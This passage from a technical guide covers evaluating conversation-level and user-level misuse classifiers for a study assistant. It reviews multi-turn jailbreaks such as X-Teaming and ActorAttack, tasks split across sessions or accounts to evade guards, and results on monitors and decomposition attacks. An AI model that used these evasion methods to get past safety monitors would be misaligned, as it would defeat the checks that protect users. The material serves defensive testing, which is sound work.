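Each harmful conversation also needs two turn numbers: the turn when an attentive reader could first recognize the purpose, and the turn when the assistant gives the harmful answer. People can label turns this way fairly reliably. In *TRACE*, Miah, Anika and colleagues (2026) used a five-point scale to score each user message in light of the conversation before it. The middle point is for a conversation heading towards harm whose newest message the assistant can still answer safely. Two trained annotators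 scored 200 samples and agreed closely, with a weighted kappa of 0.90 (1 would be perfect agreement).

### Four ways to supply the history

An application can give a classifier the conversation history in four main ways. To compare how many tokens the classifier processes in each, suppose a student asks ten 100-token questions and gets a 400-token answer to each, and the application runs the classifier on every question.

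| Design | What the classifier receives at each question | Tokens over ten questions | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latest message only | The new question | 1,000 | Misses harm that depends on earlier messages |
| Sliding window | The new question and the two exchanges before it | 9,500 | Loses whatever has dropped out of the window |
| Full transcript | Everything so far | 23,500 | Exceeds length limits, or reacts to old text |
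| Running risk score | The new question, the answer before it and a stored score | 4,600 | Loses whatever the score doesn't measure |

With latest-message screening, the application sends only the new question to the classifier, acts on the verdict and stores nothing. This is the cheapest and fastest design, and the cost per check doesn't rise as the conversation gets longer. However, it can't distinguish the exam from the past paper, and it struggles with ordinary follow-ups such as "now do part b", which make no sense without the earlier messages.

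A sliding window adds a fixed number of earlier turns, as OpenAI's ten-turn default does. The cost and delay of each check stop growing once the window is full, but the oldest text drops out. If the student mentions the exam in her first message and then asks enough questions, the classifier receives only the questions. The same message can therefore get a different verdict depending on how much small talk came before it.

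When the classifier checks the full transcript, the application resends the whole conversation with each question. No earlier text is lost, but each check is longer than the one before, so the total computation grows roughly with the square of the conversation's length. Some classifiers can reduce this by reusing their work on text they have already processed. Long conversations may also exceed the service's input limit.

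A running risk score replaces the earlier text with a few numbers that the program updates after each turn. In principle, the tenth check then takes no more computation than the second. Mishra and colleagues' program tracks how far the conversation has moved from its opening topic, how much sensitive information the assistant has disclosed, and whether the assistant is refusing less often. CRA-Net, a small neural network with about 52,000 parameters, combines these signals with a few others, such as the length of each answer.

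The saving is smaller in practice. CRA-Net needs 0.2 milliseconds for an eight-turn conversation, but computing the three signals takes 73 milliseconds per turn. That rises to 407 milliseconds at 32 turns and 1,743 at 128, because the program recomputes the signals over the whole conversation each time. In the same paper, Llama Guard 3 took 84 milliseconds to check a full eight-turn transcript. The paper also reports about 1.2 seconds for Qwen3Guard, but the table it cites has no timing for that model. A company would need to measure a running score to know whether it is faster.

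A full-transcript guard can give a verdict at each turn too, if the application sends it the transcript so far after every message, as the costs in the table assume. Mishra and colleagues also criticize these guards for giving one verdict on a finished conversation, too late to intervene, but this applies only if the application waits until the conversation ends to send the transcript.

### Replaying the same conversations

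To find out what history contributes, the evaluator runs the same conversations through one classifier several times and changes only the history.

1. Record a set of conversations with the assistant and freeze the text, including the assistant's answers.
2. Pair each harmful conversation with a harmless one on the same topic, with the same number of turns and about the same amount of text. The same people should write both.
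3. At each user message, build the input for each design, send it to the same version of the classifier, and record the score.
4. On the tuning half of the set, choose a threshold for each design that flags the same share of harmless conversations, for example 1%.
5. On the held-back half, compare the designs conversation by conversation, with the same paired test as for reworded requests.

A simple running score can use the same classifier as the other designs. The evaluator takes the score for the newest message and adds a fraction of the previous total, say 80%. Several mildly suspicious messages in a row then add up to a flag. This wouldn't catch the student with the exam, whose messages would all score close to zero, but it shows with little extra work whether adding up weak signals helps.

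OpenAI's jailbreak check is a convenient place to start because the evaluator can shorten its window to a single turn without changing anything else. OpenAI publishes an AUC of 0.928 for the check, measured on conversations, which makes it more relevant here than most vendors' scores. A single AUC can't show how much of the result depends on the earlier turns, but running the check on the same conversations with a ten-turn window and a one-turn window would.

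The designs need separate thresholds because a transcript is a different kind of text from a single message. *UNIGUARD* (Pham, Vu and colleagues, 2026) found that guard models often fail when a familiar harm appears in an unfamiliar format, and that their confidence scores also become unreliable. Further training on the same safety cases in several formats raised the smallest Qwen3Guard model's F1 score by 56.6 points on a benchmark of agent activity logs. F1 combines detection rate and precision on a scale up to 100, so the original model can't have scored above 43.4. Chats look much more like single prompts than agent logs do, so the effect on ordinary conversations is probably smaller.

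The evaluator can separate the effect of the history's content from the effect of its length by repeating the test with an equally long history from an unrelated harmless conversation. If the scores change as much as they did with the real history, the classifier is reacting to length or format.

A frozen replay can't capture how a flag changes the rest of a conversation. In live use, the student rewords the question or gives up after a flag, and an attacker tries something else. The replay measures whether and when the classifier flags a fixed conversation, so the test of the full application has to cover what people do next.

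### Counting flags that come too late

The conversation-level detection rate is the share of harmful conversations in which the classifier flags at least one turn. The conversation-level false-positive rate is the same share for harmless conversations. Time to detection is the number of turns by which the first flag comes before or after the harmful answer. If the answer comes at turn eight, a first flag at turn six is two turns early, and one at turn eleven is three turns late.

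Suppose an evaluator replays 100 harmful conversations, all of which contain a harmful answer, and gets these invented results.

| First flag | Conversations |
|---|---|
| On a message before the one that draws the harmful answer | 20 |
| On the message that draws the harmful answer | 25 |
| After the harmful answer | 25 |
| Never | 30 |

The detection rate is 70%, but only 45 of the 100 flags come in time to prevent the harmful answer. In the other 55 conversations, the user gets the harmful answer. With this sample size, the margin of error on the 45% is about ten percentage points.

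Even the 45% figure holds only if the application waits for the verdict before it shows the answer. If the study assistant runs the check while the model is writing, to spare students the delay, the 25 flags on the decisive message may arrive after part of the answer is on the screen. In the worst case, only 20 flags arrive in time.

Which figure matters more depends on how the company uses a flag. Suppose a second classifier flags only 60 of the conversations, but 55 of them in time. It would be better for blocking answers, while the first would be better for a team that reviews logs the next morning and can suspend accounts.

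Average time to detection is a poor summary because the 30 missed conversations have no detection time and are left out of the average. A classifier that catches only the obvious cases can therefore have a very low average. Reporting the four counts in the table is safer.

A classifier can also raise early flags because it flags too much. One that flagged every opening message would have a perfect time to detection. Mishra and colleagues report a milder case with two versions of CRA-Net, both set to catch about 90% of harmful conversations. One version raised its first flag an average of 1.8 turns before the end and flagged 0.8% of harmless conversations. The other raised its first flag an average of 3.7 turns before the end but flagged 29.2% of harmless conversations. Elsewhere the paper defines the same measure relative to the turn when the attack begins, so anyone comparing such figures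 needs to check which definition was used.

### When length gives the answer away

The harmless conversations have to match the harmful ones in length, or a classifier could tell them apart by length alone. For example, Mishra and colleagues used a version of CoSafe, a public collection of attacks on chatbots, in which all 750 gradual attacks have three user messages and all 1,050 comparison conversations have one. A program that only counted messages would separate the two groups perfectly, with an AUROC of 1.0.

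Their simplest running score, a weighted average of the three signals, reached an AUROC of 0.9999 on this set. When they compared the same 750 attacks with 132 harmless conversations from ShareGPT, a collection of chats that users have shared, the AUROC fell to 0.083, even though these conversations also had three user messages each. This is far worse than guessing: a random harmless conversation scored above a random attack about 92% of the time. The score rises when the subject changes, and ordinary users change the subject more than attackers do.

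A second flaw in CoSafe's comparison conversations is that many of them are direct attacks in a single message. GPT-4o-mini, prompted to judge the whole transcript, had an AUROC of only 0.659. At a detection rate of 90%, it also flagged 91% of the comparison group. Many of those flags were probably correct, because a direct attack is harmful too, and so a classifier that judges harm well can score worse on this set than a program that counts messages.

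The paper reports these problems and treats CoSafe as a diagnostic. The length check for single messages also applies to whole conversations. A score based only on the number of turns, or only on the number of words, should have an AUROC close to 0.5.

Matching pairs for length and topic isn't enough if they differ in some other way. In one part of the paper's own benchmark, the user collects facts about invented people in the harmful conversations and asks about historical figures such as Marie Curie in the harmless ones. The program's name detector recognized the famous names more often, so the weighted score usually ranked the harmless conversations as riskier, with an AUROC of 0.159.

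### Synthetic and human-written conversations

Mishra and colleagues built that benchmark, CRA-Bench, from templates. The largest version has 2,000 conversations of eight user messages each, half of them harmful, in five attack families. Their second test combines the 750 gradual attacks in CoSafe, which they describe as human-authored, with 222 harmless ShareGPT conversations. Each conversation in this test has three user messages. They trained CRA-Net only on the synthetic conversations and gave the two guard models full transcripts but no extra training.

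| System | AUROC, synthetic | AUROC, human-written |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3, 1B version | 0.996 | 0.695 |
| CRA-Net | 0.864 to 0.998, by attack family | 0.919 |
| Qwen3Guard, 0.6B version | 0.992 | 0.997 |

The two guard models look interchangeable on the synthetic conversations. On the human-written ones, Llama Guard's score falls by 0.30, while Qwen3Guard's doesn't fall. A company that tested only on synthetic conversations would have no reason to prefer one over the other. The result is for the smallest Llama Guard 3 model, so it may not apply to the 8B version.

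Templates make a test easy because they repeat the same sentences. In the first version of the benchmark, 1,200 conversations with eight user messages each contained only 1,197 different user messages. CRA-Net had an AUROC of 0.993 on that version, but only 0.829 after GPT-4o-mini paraphrased the templates and CRA-Net was retrained. Mishra and colleagues conclude that part of the first score came from memorized wording.

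CRA-Net also did poorly on attack families missing from its training data. When it was trained on four families and tested on the fifth, its AUROC averaged 0.628. For requests divided into harmless-looking parts, the AUROC was 0.339, worse than chance. The paper therefore doesn't recommend CRA-Net as a general guard for new kinds of attack.

With the threshold chosen on synthetic conversations, CRA-Net caught only 20.7% of the human-written attacks, at a false-positive rate of 1.8%. The ranking carried over to the new conversations but the threshold didn't, so a company would have to choose a new threshold on conversations like its own.

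The paper also reports that both guard models flagged every harmless conversation when set to catch 90% of the attacks. This could be true for Llama Guard. If it gives only yes-or-no verdicts, an AUROC of 0.695 means its detection rate is 39 percentage points above its false-positive rate. If that detection rate is below 90%, the only way to reach 90% is to flag everything.

The figure for Qwen3Guard can't be right. If reaching 90% detection required flagging every harmless conversation, the ROC curve would stay below 90% until its last point, and the area under it could be at most 0.9, but the reported area is 0.997. The most likely explanation is that the test program set the threshold incorrectly. Because of the error, we can't know how many false alarms Qwen3Guard would raise in use.

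Even the 0.997 may overstate Qwen3Guard's performance. The attacks and the harmless conversations come from different sources, and Mishra and colleagues removed ShareGPT conversations that contained unsafe keywords. The set has no long, harmless conversations about sensitive topics, such as a toxicology student asking about poisons for an hour. A classifier could therefore do well by recognizing sensitive topics, without following how a conversation develops.

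More importantly for a company choosing a design, the study never tests the same classifier with different amounts of history. Its two baselines, "turn-max" and "sliding-window", use only the signal for how far the conversation has moved from its opening, so they don't test how well a classifier works when it reads only the latest message or a window of text. The study shows that some classifiers handle short transcripts well, but not how much the earlier messages helped. Qwen3Guard, for example, might have caught most of the attacks from the last message alone.

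### Attacks that adapt to refusals

The survey of jailbreak defences that defined the pass guardrail rate compared single-prompt and multi-turn attacks on Llama-3-8B, using the same 100 harmful instructions and no classifier. Five single-prompt methods succeeded on between 2% and 49% of the instructions. X-Teaming, which plans a conversation and revises the plan when the model resists, succeeded on 91%.

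This is evidence about the model, not about whether a classifier would have detected the attack, though a model that fails during a long conversation does make classifiers more important. The comparison also mixes the effect of conversation with the effect of the attacker's effort. When Miah and colleagues gave a strong single-prompt attack ten attempts at each request, it succeeded on 90.8% of requests against Llama-3.1-8B, while seven multi-turn attacks averaged 74.9% against the same model.

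The survey also tested three guards that it classes as session-level, meaning they rely on both sides of the dialogue. The table gives the attack success rates.

| Guard | Success of ActorAttack | Success of X-Teaming |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22.7% | 91% |
| Llama Guard | 22.3% | 96% |
| WildGuard | 14.8% | 95% |
| GuardReasoner | 10.7% | 95% |

ActorAttack approaches its target through related people and things. This test used a fixed set of 600 ActorAttack prompts, and two of the guards reduced the attack's success. None of the guards reduced X-Teaming's success. Its slightly higher success rates with a guard are probably due to chance, since X-Teaming writes new conversations each time and the test has only 100 instructions.

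These results are discouraging, but they don't isolate the benefit of giving a guard the conversation history, because the session-level guards also receive the model's answer. ActorAttack succeeded 15.0% of the time against WildGuard run only on the input, almost the same as against the session-level version. GuardReasoner did somewhat better as a session-level guard, where the attack succeeded 10.7% of the time, compared with 14.3% on the input alone.

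Miah and colleagues sent Llama Guard 3 8B the full conversation after each answer, instructed it to consider what the user's requests were building towards, and replaced any answer it flagged with a refusal. Across seven multi-turn attacks, the average success rate fell from 74.9% to 55.1%.

That average covers very different results. Against one attack that escalates in small steps, the guard cut the success rate from 80.8% to 25.8%, but it only cut X-Teaming's from 90.8% to 89.2%. The attackers had several attempts at each of the 120 harmful requests, and a request counted as a success if any attempt worked. The guard could therefore have missed far fewer than 89.2% of X-Teaming's conversations, though an attacker with more attempts would still get through.

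A filter called NBF was even less consistent across attacks than CRA-Net. It tracks the state of the conversation and steps in when the next turn would lead to a state it has learned to treat as unsafe. It held the success rate of two of the attacks to 7.5%, but two others succeeded more than 85% of the time.

TRACE, the model that is the paper's main subject, did best, with an average success rate of 14.5%. It is the answering model itself, trained to write out an assessment of the conversation before each reply, so a company can't rent it as a separate check on another vendor's model. Its result is still good evidence that the conversation history contains useful information and that a model with the right training can use it.

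### Whether more context makes a classifier worse

A company could reasonably object that including earlier messages may do more harm than good. Longer inputs are more likely to contain something that triggers the classifier. If a literature student pastes a threatening letter into their second question, a classifier that screens only the latest message processes the letter once, but one that screens the full transcript processes it again with every later question and may block the student for the rest of the session. Long transcripts can also cause dilution, where the classifier misses a short harmful request among pages of harmless text.

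Some false alarms accumulate under any design, because every message is another chance for one. A classifier that wrongly flags 1% of harmless messages would flag 9.6% of ten-message conversations at least once if the errors were independent (1 − 0.99¹⁰). For the study assistant, that would be about 960 of its 10,000 daily conversations. In practice, errors cluster in the same conversations, so the share would be lower. Resending old text makes the errors cluster more, so fewer students get false alarms, but those who do get more of them.

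The best evidence for the objection comes from CRA-Net. With thresholds chosen to catch 90% of synthetic attacks, one version flagged 80% of 1,000 ordinary ShareGPT conversations, and another flagged all of them. Mishra and colleagues solved this by using the ShareGPT conversations to choose the threshold instead. For the second version, raising the threshold from 0.476 to 0.492 reduced the false-positive rate from 100% to zero.

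The paper presents that setting as ready for deployment, but the margin is so small that a slight difference between ShareGPT users and a company's own users could bring all the false alarms back. It also reports that detection rose from 90% to 100% when the threshold went up. Raising a threshold can only remove flags, so either at least one of those figures is wrong or the two come from different scores.

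Other results count against the objection. One family of conversations in CRA-Bench contains a harmful request hidden among long harmless messages, which tests dilution directly. Both guard models separated these conversations perfectly from their harmless partners. In an earlier version of the benchmark, GPT-4o-mini read full transcripts and flagged none of the 120 harmless conversations in the test split. But these are the template conversations on which Llama Guard also looked nearly perfect, and they are only eight user messages long.

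TRACE provides better evidence. In multi-turn attacks, it detected at least one sign of manipulation in 4% of conversations at the first turn and 85% by the seventh. In harmless conversations, the share stayed close to zero at every turn, so longer histories alone didn't raise it. Sensitive topics are less well covered. Miah and colleagues built training data that includes 600 harmless conversations about them, but these have at most four user messages each. The benchmarks of sensitive but harmless requests contain only single prompts. A long, harmless conversation about poisons would be a harder test.

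Conversation history can also prevent false alarms. The literature student's letter looks like a threat on its own, but like coursework after a message naming the novel. Extra text can't reduce how well an ideal classifier could detect jailbreaks, but real classifiers don't always ignore irrelevant text, so whether history helps depends on the product.

Two small additions to the replay can show how dilution and lingering false alarms affect a particular classifier. To test for dilution, the evaluator takes harmful messages that the classifier flags on their own, puts 5, 10 and 20 turns of harmless conversation before them, and counts how many it still flags. To test for lingering false alarms, the evaluator finds harmless conversations with one early false alarm and counts how many later turns the classifier also flags.

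If the classifier fails the dilution test but the full transcript still catches attacks that single messages miss, the company can run both checks, for instance by screening every new message alone and the full transcript at every third question. In the ten-question example, this takes 8,800 tokens instead of 23,500. The combined false-positive rate can't exceed the sum of the two separate rates. However, a flag that depends on the transcript may arrive up to two questions late. The time-to-detection counts will show how often that delay lets a harmful answer through.

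## Testing tasks split across separate requests

A user asks the study assistant for a sample answer to a history coursework question. He then asks for another in a plainer style and one with a different argument, each in a new chat, and continues until he has forty answers to sell to other students. The company would want to stop him, but each chat contains only one request, and honest students send requests like it every day.

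A split task is a harmful task divided into requests that each look harmless. Someone who reads the whole transcript of a worsening conversation can recognize its purpose, but every transcript from a split task looks ordinary. The pieces may be in different sessions, different accounts or separate steps of an agent's work, and a classifier can judge them together only if some program links them first. Infosecurity Magazine's *Cybercriminals Bypass AI Safety Controls by Splitting Malicious Tasks Across Multiple Sessions* (2026) describes research by the security group Cisco Talos that found offenders dividing malicious work this way.

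Linking the separate requests may not be enough to detect misuse. A lecturer preparing a marking exercise might ask for forty sample answers in the same words as the essay seller. The limit on detection then applies to the linked history too, because no classifier could tell the two users apart without further information.

### Finding tasks that are worth splitting

A split task is a useful test only if the assistant would not answer the whole request directly and a weak model without safety training could not answer it either. Otherwise, the user has no reason to split the task or doesn't need the assistant at all. *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) introduces a test set built around these two conditions, called Benchmarks for Stateful Defenses (BSD).

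GPT-4.1 rewrote multiple-choice questions from WMDP, a public test of hazardous knowledge, to make them more harmful. Three filters then removed nearly all of the rewritten questions.

| Stage | Biology questions left |
|---|---|
| Candidates | 4,800 |
| Three strong models that will answer such questions agree on the answer | 4,042 |
| A safety-trained Claude model refuses the question | 1,227 |
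| Weak models answer it wrongly in at least four of five runs | 50 |

The three rounds of generation described in the paper's appendix add up to 7,500 candidates, not 4,800, so either 1.0% or 0.7% of candidates survived. Brown and colleagues also produced 15 cybersecurity questions. They share the set only with researchers who apply for access.

The filters make BSD much more relevant than a set of requests that any model would answer, but 50 questions is a small sample for measuring detection, no matter how many pieces they are split into.

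### From single requests to user histories

To test detectors on single requests, Brown and colleagues labelled each piece by the question it came from. They counted pieces of BSD questions as harmful and pieces of the original WMDP questions as harmless, because Claude models answer more than 99.9% of the original WMDP questions. Both groups cover similar topics, so a detector can't score well just by flagging biology.

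| Detector | AUC on jailbreak prompts | AUC on pieces of split tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B as released | 0.71 | 0.60 |
| The same model after training on a fifth of the prompts | 0.89 | 0.76 |

An AUC of 0.60 is only a little better than guessing. The trained model's 0.76 is probably higher than it would be against other attackers, because the same attacker model wrote both the training and the test prompts.

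Brown and colleagues then judged users instead of requests. Their first version read each user's most recent requests. It worked when about half of those requests were harmful, but failed when the user sent so many harmless requests that the harmful ones were no longer among the most recent. Their second version scored every request and kept the 30 most suspicious from the user's history. A model then read those 30 together and decided whether the user was harmful.

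This buffer raised the AUC from 0.76 to 0.79 with the trained Llama Guard and from 0.71 to 0.86 with Llama-3-70B, a larger general model. History therefore improved detection much more with a model that could reason about how the requests fit together.

With the threshold set to catch 90% of harmful users, however, only 13% to 19% of the buffer's flags were correct. (The paper's "false-positive rates" column gives the share of flags that are wrong, which is not the usual meaning of the term.) The share of flags that are correct would be even lower in an application where harmful users are rarer than in the test.

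Brown and colleagues present the buffer as effective even when harmful requests are rare, because precision stayed in that range when only one in 4,000 of a harmful user's requests was harmful. But the histories they describe contain at most 400 requests. At one in 4,000, fewer than 10% of harmful users would have a harmful request in their history. The rest would have only harmless requests, so a detector could catch 90% of harmful users only by flagging nearly 90% of harmless users too. Unless that test used longer histories, the steady precision mostly reflects the proportion of harmful users in the sample.

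### When all the pieces share one context

Results look far better when the pieces arrive in a single conversation. *Monitoring Decomposition Attacks with Lightweight Sequential Monitors* (2026), a paper at the ICLR machine-learning conference, introduces a dataset of 4,634 tasks with split versions, including agent tasks, image requests and questions. After each new piece, a small prompted model judges everything so far. The paper, which calls defending against such attacks "surprisingly easy", reports a defence success rate of 93%, better than Llama Guard 4 and OpenAI's o3-mini, with 90% lower cost and 50% lower latency. It also reports that the monitor stayed robust when random harmless tasks came between the pieces and when an automated attacker searched for weaknesses.

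That conclusion applies to pieces of a task that appear in the same context. The essay seller's forty chats would reach this monitor as separate conversations unless the company joined them first.

In a later study, *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026) had a language model turn 582 harmful and 583 harmless split tasks into full agent transcripts. A monitor that read all of a transcript so far had an AUC of 0.96 and caught 95.6% of the harmful tasks at a false-positive rate of up to 10%. At a 10% rate, a monitor on the study assistant could wrongly flag about 1,000 of its 10,000 daily conversations.

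A monitor that read only the agent's newest message still had an AUC of 0.90 and caught 78.4%. So in many of these tasks, a single step was suspicious by itself once the agent began to act on it. BSD's pieces were much less suspicious individually, although the two tests also differ in their detectors and in whether the detector reads requests or actions. An evaluator should always run a single-request detector on the pieces first, because if it scores high, the test is a poor measure of whether a detector can link requests.

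Pramod and colleagues also measured when the first flag came. They defined a harm window that opens when the agent first commits to something harmful and closes when it carries out the overall goal. The monitor that caught 95.6% of harmful tasks raised its first flag inside that window for only 17% of harmful tasks, and the best design did so for 50%. Nearly all the other first flags came too early.

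An early flag can prevent harm, so the 17% understates the monitor's value to a company that blocks requests. In a sample of 21 early flags, only one came before any harmful content appeared. But early flags can also affect people who would have received nothing harmful. When the assistant refused the first harmful step, the monitors that judged the agent's actions still flagged 28% to 48% of conversations on most models. Pramod and colleagues caution that their results don't show whether monitors withstand a deliberate adversary.

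### Linking requests without knowing the user

*TwinGate* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026), a research system, is instead designed for a defender who receives all users' requests as one anonymous stream, in mixed order and without account names, session numbers or network addresses. Switching accounts therefore gives a user no advantage.

TwinGate converts each request into two lists of numbers and compares them with those of earlier requests. The first list represents the request's ordinary meaning. If it shows that a new request nearly repeats an old one, TwinGate gives the new request the same verdict. The second list comes from a model that Sun and colleagues trained to place pieces of the same harmful goal close together, even when they have little in common on the surface. If the new request isn't a repeat but its second list is close to that of any earlier request, TwinGate blocks it.

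In the test, TwinGate blocked at least one request in about 76% of harmful tasks and wrongly blocked fewer than 0.2% of harmless requests. The first block came at request 2.65 on average, after the model had answered one or two requests. Requiring three similar earlier requests instead of one lowered detection to 51%. A monitor that read a fixed window of recent requests had a false-positive rate above 10% in the same mixed stream, but a window is poorly suited to a stream where neighbouring requests come from unrelated users.

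TwinGate cut an automated attacker's success rate from about 99% to 9%. Attackers who adapted to it, including one with full access to its model, succeeded 16% to 18% of the time.

The test includes 250,625 harmless tasks that the same models had split, so a detector cannot succeed just by recognizing the style of a split request. But Sun and colleagues took the harmless tasks from general instruction datasets, removing anything the source or Llama Guard had marked as unsafe, and took the harmful tasks from safety benchmarks. The two groups therefore differ in topic as well as purpose, and the false-positive rate leaves out the harmless requests that are hardest to judge.

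Two hundred toxicology students using the study assistant may ask related questions about the same poison in the same week. TwinGate could block one student because a stranger asked something related an hour earlier. A company considering this kind of system should test it with a whole class's questions.

### Could a better check on each agent step be enough?

An agent system can also split a task by itself, with a planning model dividing one request into steps for other agents. One agent might retrieve student records and another might send a report outside the university. Each step can be routine, but together they might release personal data.

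Ahad, Hossain and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Intent Fragmentation*, claim to prove that no better classifier for individual steps can close this gap. They tested 14 office requests, each of which produced a plan with three steps. All 42 steps passed the two classifiers that formed the system's safety check, yet 10 of the 14 plans violated company policy. (The abstract says that every step passed six types of classifier, but one of them, WildGuard, flagged 16 of the 42, along with 7 of 24 harmless steps.)

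The claim rests on two theorems. The first defines a plan's fragmentation score as one minus the highest score that any classifier gives to any step. A plan then evades every classifier with threshold τ exactly when its fragmentation score is above 1 − τ. This only restates that every step scores below the threshold. A better classifier would give the steps different scores, so the theorem doesn't limit how well one could detect such plans.

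The second theorem shows that checking single steps cannot help when a plan is unsafe but each of its steps is safe. As evidence that the steps in its plans are safe, the paper reports that existing classifiers passed them, but its other evidence suggests that some were unsafe. When a language model looked for violations within single steps, it found one in each of the 14 plans. In 12 of the plans, at least one step scored 4 out of 5 for violating policy when judged alone, which is high enough for a whole plan to count as a violation.

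That doesn't show a better check on steps would work, because the model that did the scoring also wrongly flagged 36% of the requests rewritten to comply with policy. But the proof can't rule out that such a check would work. The harmless comparison plans also differed from the harmful ones within single steps, for example by using internal channels instead of external ones. A classifier given the company's rules might have detected this difference.

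If every step of a harmful plan also appears in some harmless plan, a classifier that receives the steps separately can't catch the harmful plan without also flagging a harmless one. An evaluator can build such harmful plans for the test. The same limit applies to long files that a gateway cuts into pieces.

Ahad and colleagues recommend checking the whole plan before any agent acts, which is sensible whether or not the proof holds. They report that their plan check, combined with a set of data-flow rules, caught all 10 violations with no false alarms. But they counted a plan as a violation only if the plan check had flagged it, which guaranteed the perfect detection rate. They also tested only eight harmless plans, so the true false-positive rate could be as high as about 32%.

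### Building the test

For the study assistant, the test can use academic dishonesty, which avoids dangerous material.

1. Label each task as a whole. Two people read all the pieces together and decide whether the company should have provided the combined result. Two others read each piece alone and confirm that it looks harmless. The first pair also marks the piece at which the user has enough to complete the task.
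2. Pair each harmful task with a harmless one, as for conversations, and split both into the same number of pieces. Some pairs should differ only in how the pieces combine.
3. Mix the pieces into realistic histories. A student who sends ten messages a day sends 840 in a twelve-week term, so a six-piece task would make up one message in 140. The evaluator should keep all six pieces and vary the number of harmless messages around them, for example with 60, 600 and 6,000 messages in total.
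4. Vary the gap between the pieces, from minutes to weeks. At least one gap should be slightly shorter than the period for which the system keeps its history, and one slightly longer.
5. Send everything in time order, so that each verdict depends only on earlier requests.
6. Repeat the test with every piece in a fresh account and, for a system that links requests by content, an empty store before each piece. The difference between the two results is what the history adds.

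A stateful classifier can carry information from one test run into the next. In the TwinGate experiments, an attacker's failed attempts stayed in the store and made later pieces easier to catch. The evaluator should therefore use new test accounts for every run, and a separate copy of any system that links requests across users. Without the separate copy, a test message could get a real student's question blocked.

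The arrangement of the pieces determines which systems have any chance of detecting the task.

| Where the pieces are | What could link them |
|---|---|
| One session | The conversation history |
| Several sessions in one account | A history kept for each user |
| One account, with gaps longer than the retention period | Nothing, unless the system keeps scores or summaries for longer |
| Several accounts | Similar content, or payment and device details |
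| Steps of one agent run | A check on the whole plan |

The evaluator should report detection separately for each row, because an average over all five would depend mostly on how many tasks of each kind the test happened to contain.

### Counting wrongly suspected users

For harmful tasks, the main result is the share that the system flags before the user has enough pieces to finish. The number of pieces answered before the first flag is also useful, because some partial answers are harmful on their own.

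False alarms accumulate for harmless users over a term, as they do over a conversation. If a system wrongly flags 0.2% of requests and its errors are independent, a student who sends 840 messages in a term has an 81% chance of at least one false flag (1 − 0.998⁸⁴⁰). Real errors cluster, however, and toxicology students might get most of the flags. The test should therefore include complete histories of harmless users and report how many come under suspicion in a term, with separate figures for courses that involve sensitive topics.

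Suppose the company has 20,000 users in a term, and 20 of them carry out split tasks. A system that catches 16 of the 20 and wrongly flags 1% of the other users will flag about 216 people, about 200 of them innocent. That might be acceptable if a trained person reviews each case, but not if the system suspends accounts automatically.

Some of the harmless users in the test should be hard to classify, such as the lecturer with forty sample answers, a teaching assistant who tests the same question repeatedly, and a student who returns to one distressing subject for weeks.

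### The costs of keeping a history

Pramod and colleagues describe a monitor as a surveillance mechanism over users' interactions. User-level detection makes the surveillance worse, because the company has to keep information about everyone to catch a few people. The 30-request buffer needs little storage, but it holds the most alarming things each student has written. For most students, those might be questions about illness, sex or self-harm, so leaking the buffer could do more damage than leaking the same number of random messages.

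The test with different gaps can help the company choose how long to keep this information. If the system catches 70% of split tasks with a 7-day history and 72% with a 90-day history, the company has little reason to keep the longer history. The company can also test whether storing only scores works nearly as well as storing the text.

One 40-gigabyte graphics card can hold about six million requests for TwinGate, or 60 days of the study assistant's traffic. Sun and colleagues note that keeping every request indefinitely would conflict with privacy principles, so they merge similar old requests into one entry. Performance held up when the store could hold only a quarter of all requests, even with harmful pieces spaced as far apart as possible. But each new match renews a merged entry, so even a small store could keep a trace of an old request for as long as people keep asking similar things.

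Shared accounts can also cause false alarms. If a chemistry student, a crime novelist and someone worried about a relative's medication use the same library login, their combined requests could look like those of a single dangerous user. The evaluator can test this by merging harmless histories from several users and counting how many of the merged histories the system flags.

Account switching has the opposite effect, because it divides one person's requests among several histories. Brown and colleagues acknowledge this weakness, but argue that opening accounts takes attackers time and money and can look suspicious. Providers could make switching harder with stronger identity or payment checks, but those checks would also affect every honest student and wouldn't stop a group of people from using their own real accounts.

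Finally, the company has to know who can link a student's requests. The study assistant's own server can identify the logged-in student, but the classifier vendor may receive only text and the company's access key, as with a direct call to Prompt Shields. In that case, the vendor can't tell which requests came from the same student, so the company has to keep the history itself or choose a service that accepts a user identifier. A random identifier that changes every term would let the vendor link a student's requests within a term without learning the student's name.

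A vendor that serves many companies could also link requests by content, which might catch a task that someone had split across several applications. But requests from one company's students would then affect the verdicts on another's, and neither company could reproduce the resulting flags from its own logs. Before testing such a service, the evaluator should ask whether the vendor compares requests across customers and whether the company can turn that off.

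## Measuring false alarms on ordinary traffic

Nearly all of the study assistant's 100,000 daily messages come from students who want help with their work. Suppose 0.1% of the messages, or 100 a day, are harmful, and the classifier has a detection rate of 95% and a false-positive rate of 2%. Each day it then flags 95 harmful messages and 1,998 harmless ones, so its precision is about 4.5% (95 of 2,093 flags).

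On a benchmark with equal numbers of harmful and harmless messages, the same classifier would have a precision of 97.9%. For a base rate b, a detection rate d and a false-positive rate f:

precision = (b × d) / (b × d + (1 − b) × f)

| Base rate | Correct flags a day | False flags a day | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (balanced benchmark) | 47,500 | 1,000 | 97.9% |
| 8% | 7,600 | 1,840 | 80.5% |
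| 1% | 950 | 1,980 | 32.4% |
| 0.1% | 95 | 1,998 | 4.5% |

The 8% figure for the share of malicious queries in real use comes from *PreAct-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for monitoring language models, which cites ToxicChat and WildChat. The figure is probably too high for a study assistant, since most of the toxic messages in WildChat are sexual.

Published tests often contain a far higher share of attacks than any of these estimates. In *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026) found that attacks or anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the test samples in eleven evaluations. In *From Detection to Decision* (2026), a study of prompt-injection detectors, the share was 88.2%, so a detector that flagged every sample would have had 88.2% precision.

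In *GuardrailAgent*, Chang, Chu and colleagues (2026) tested a research system that compares prompts and answers with a store of known jailbreaks. It detected 93.9% of about 1,440 jailbreaks and wrongly flagged 1.6% of 1,000 harmless prompts, so almost 99% of its flags were correct. At the same two rates, only about 5.5% of its flags would be correct on the study assistant's traffic, where jailbreaks are much rarer.

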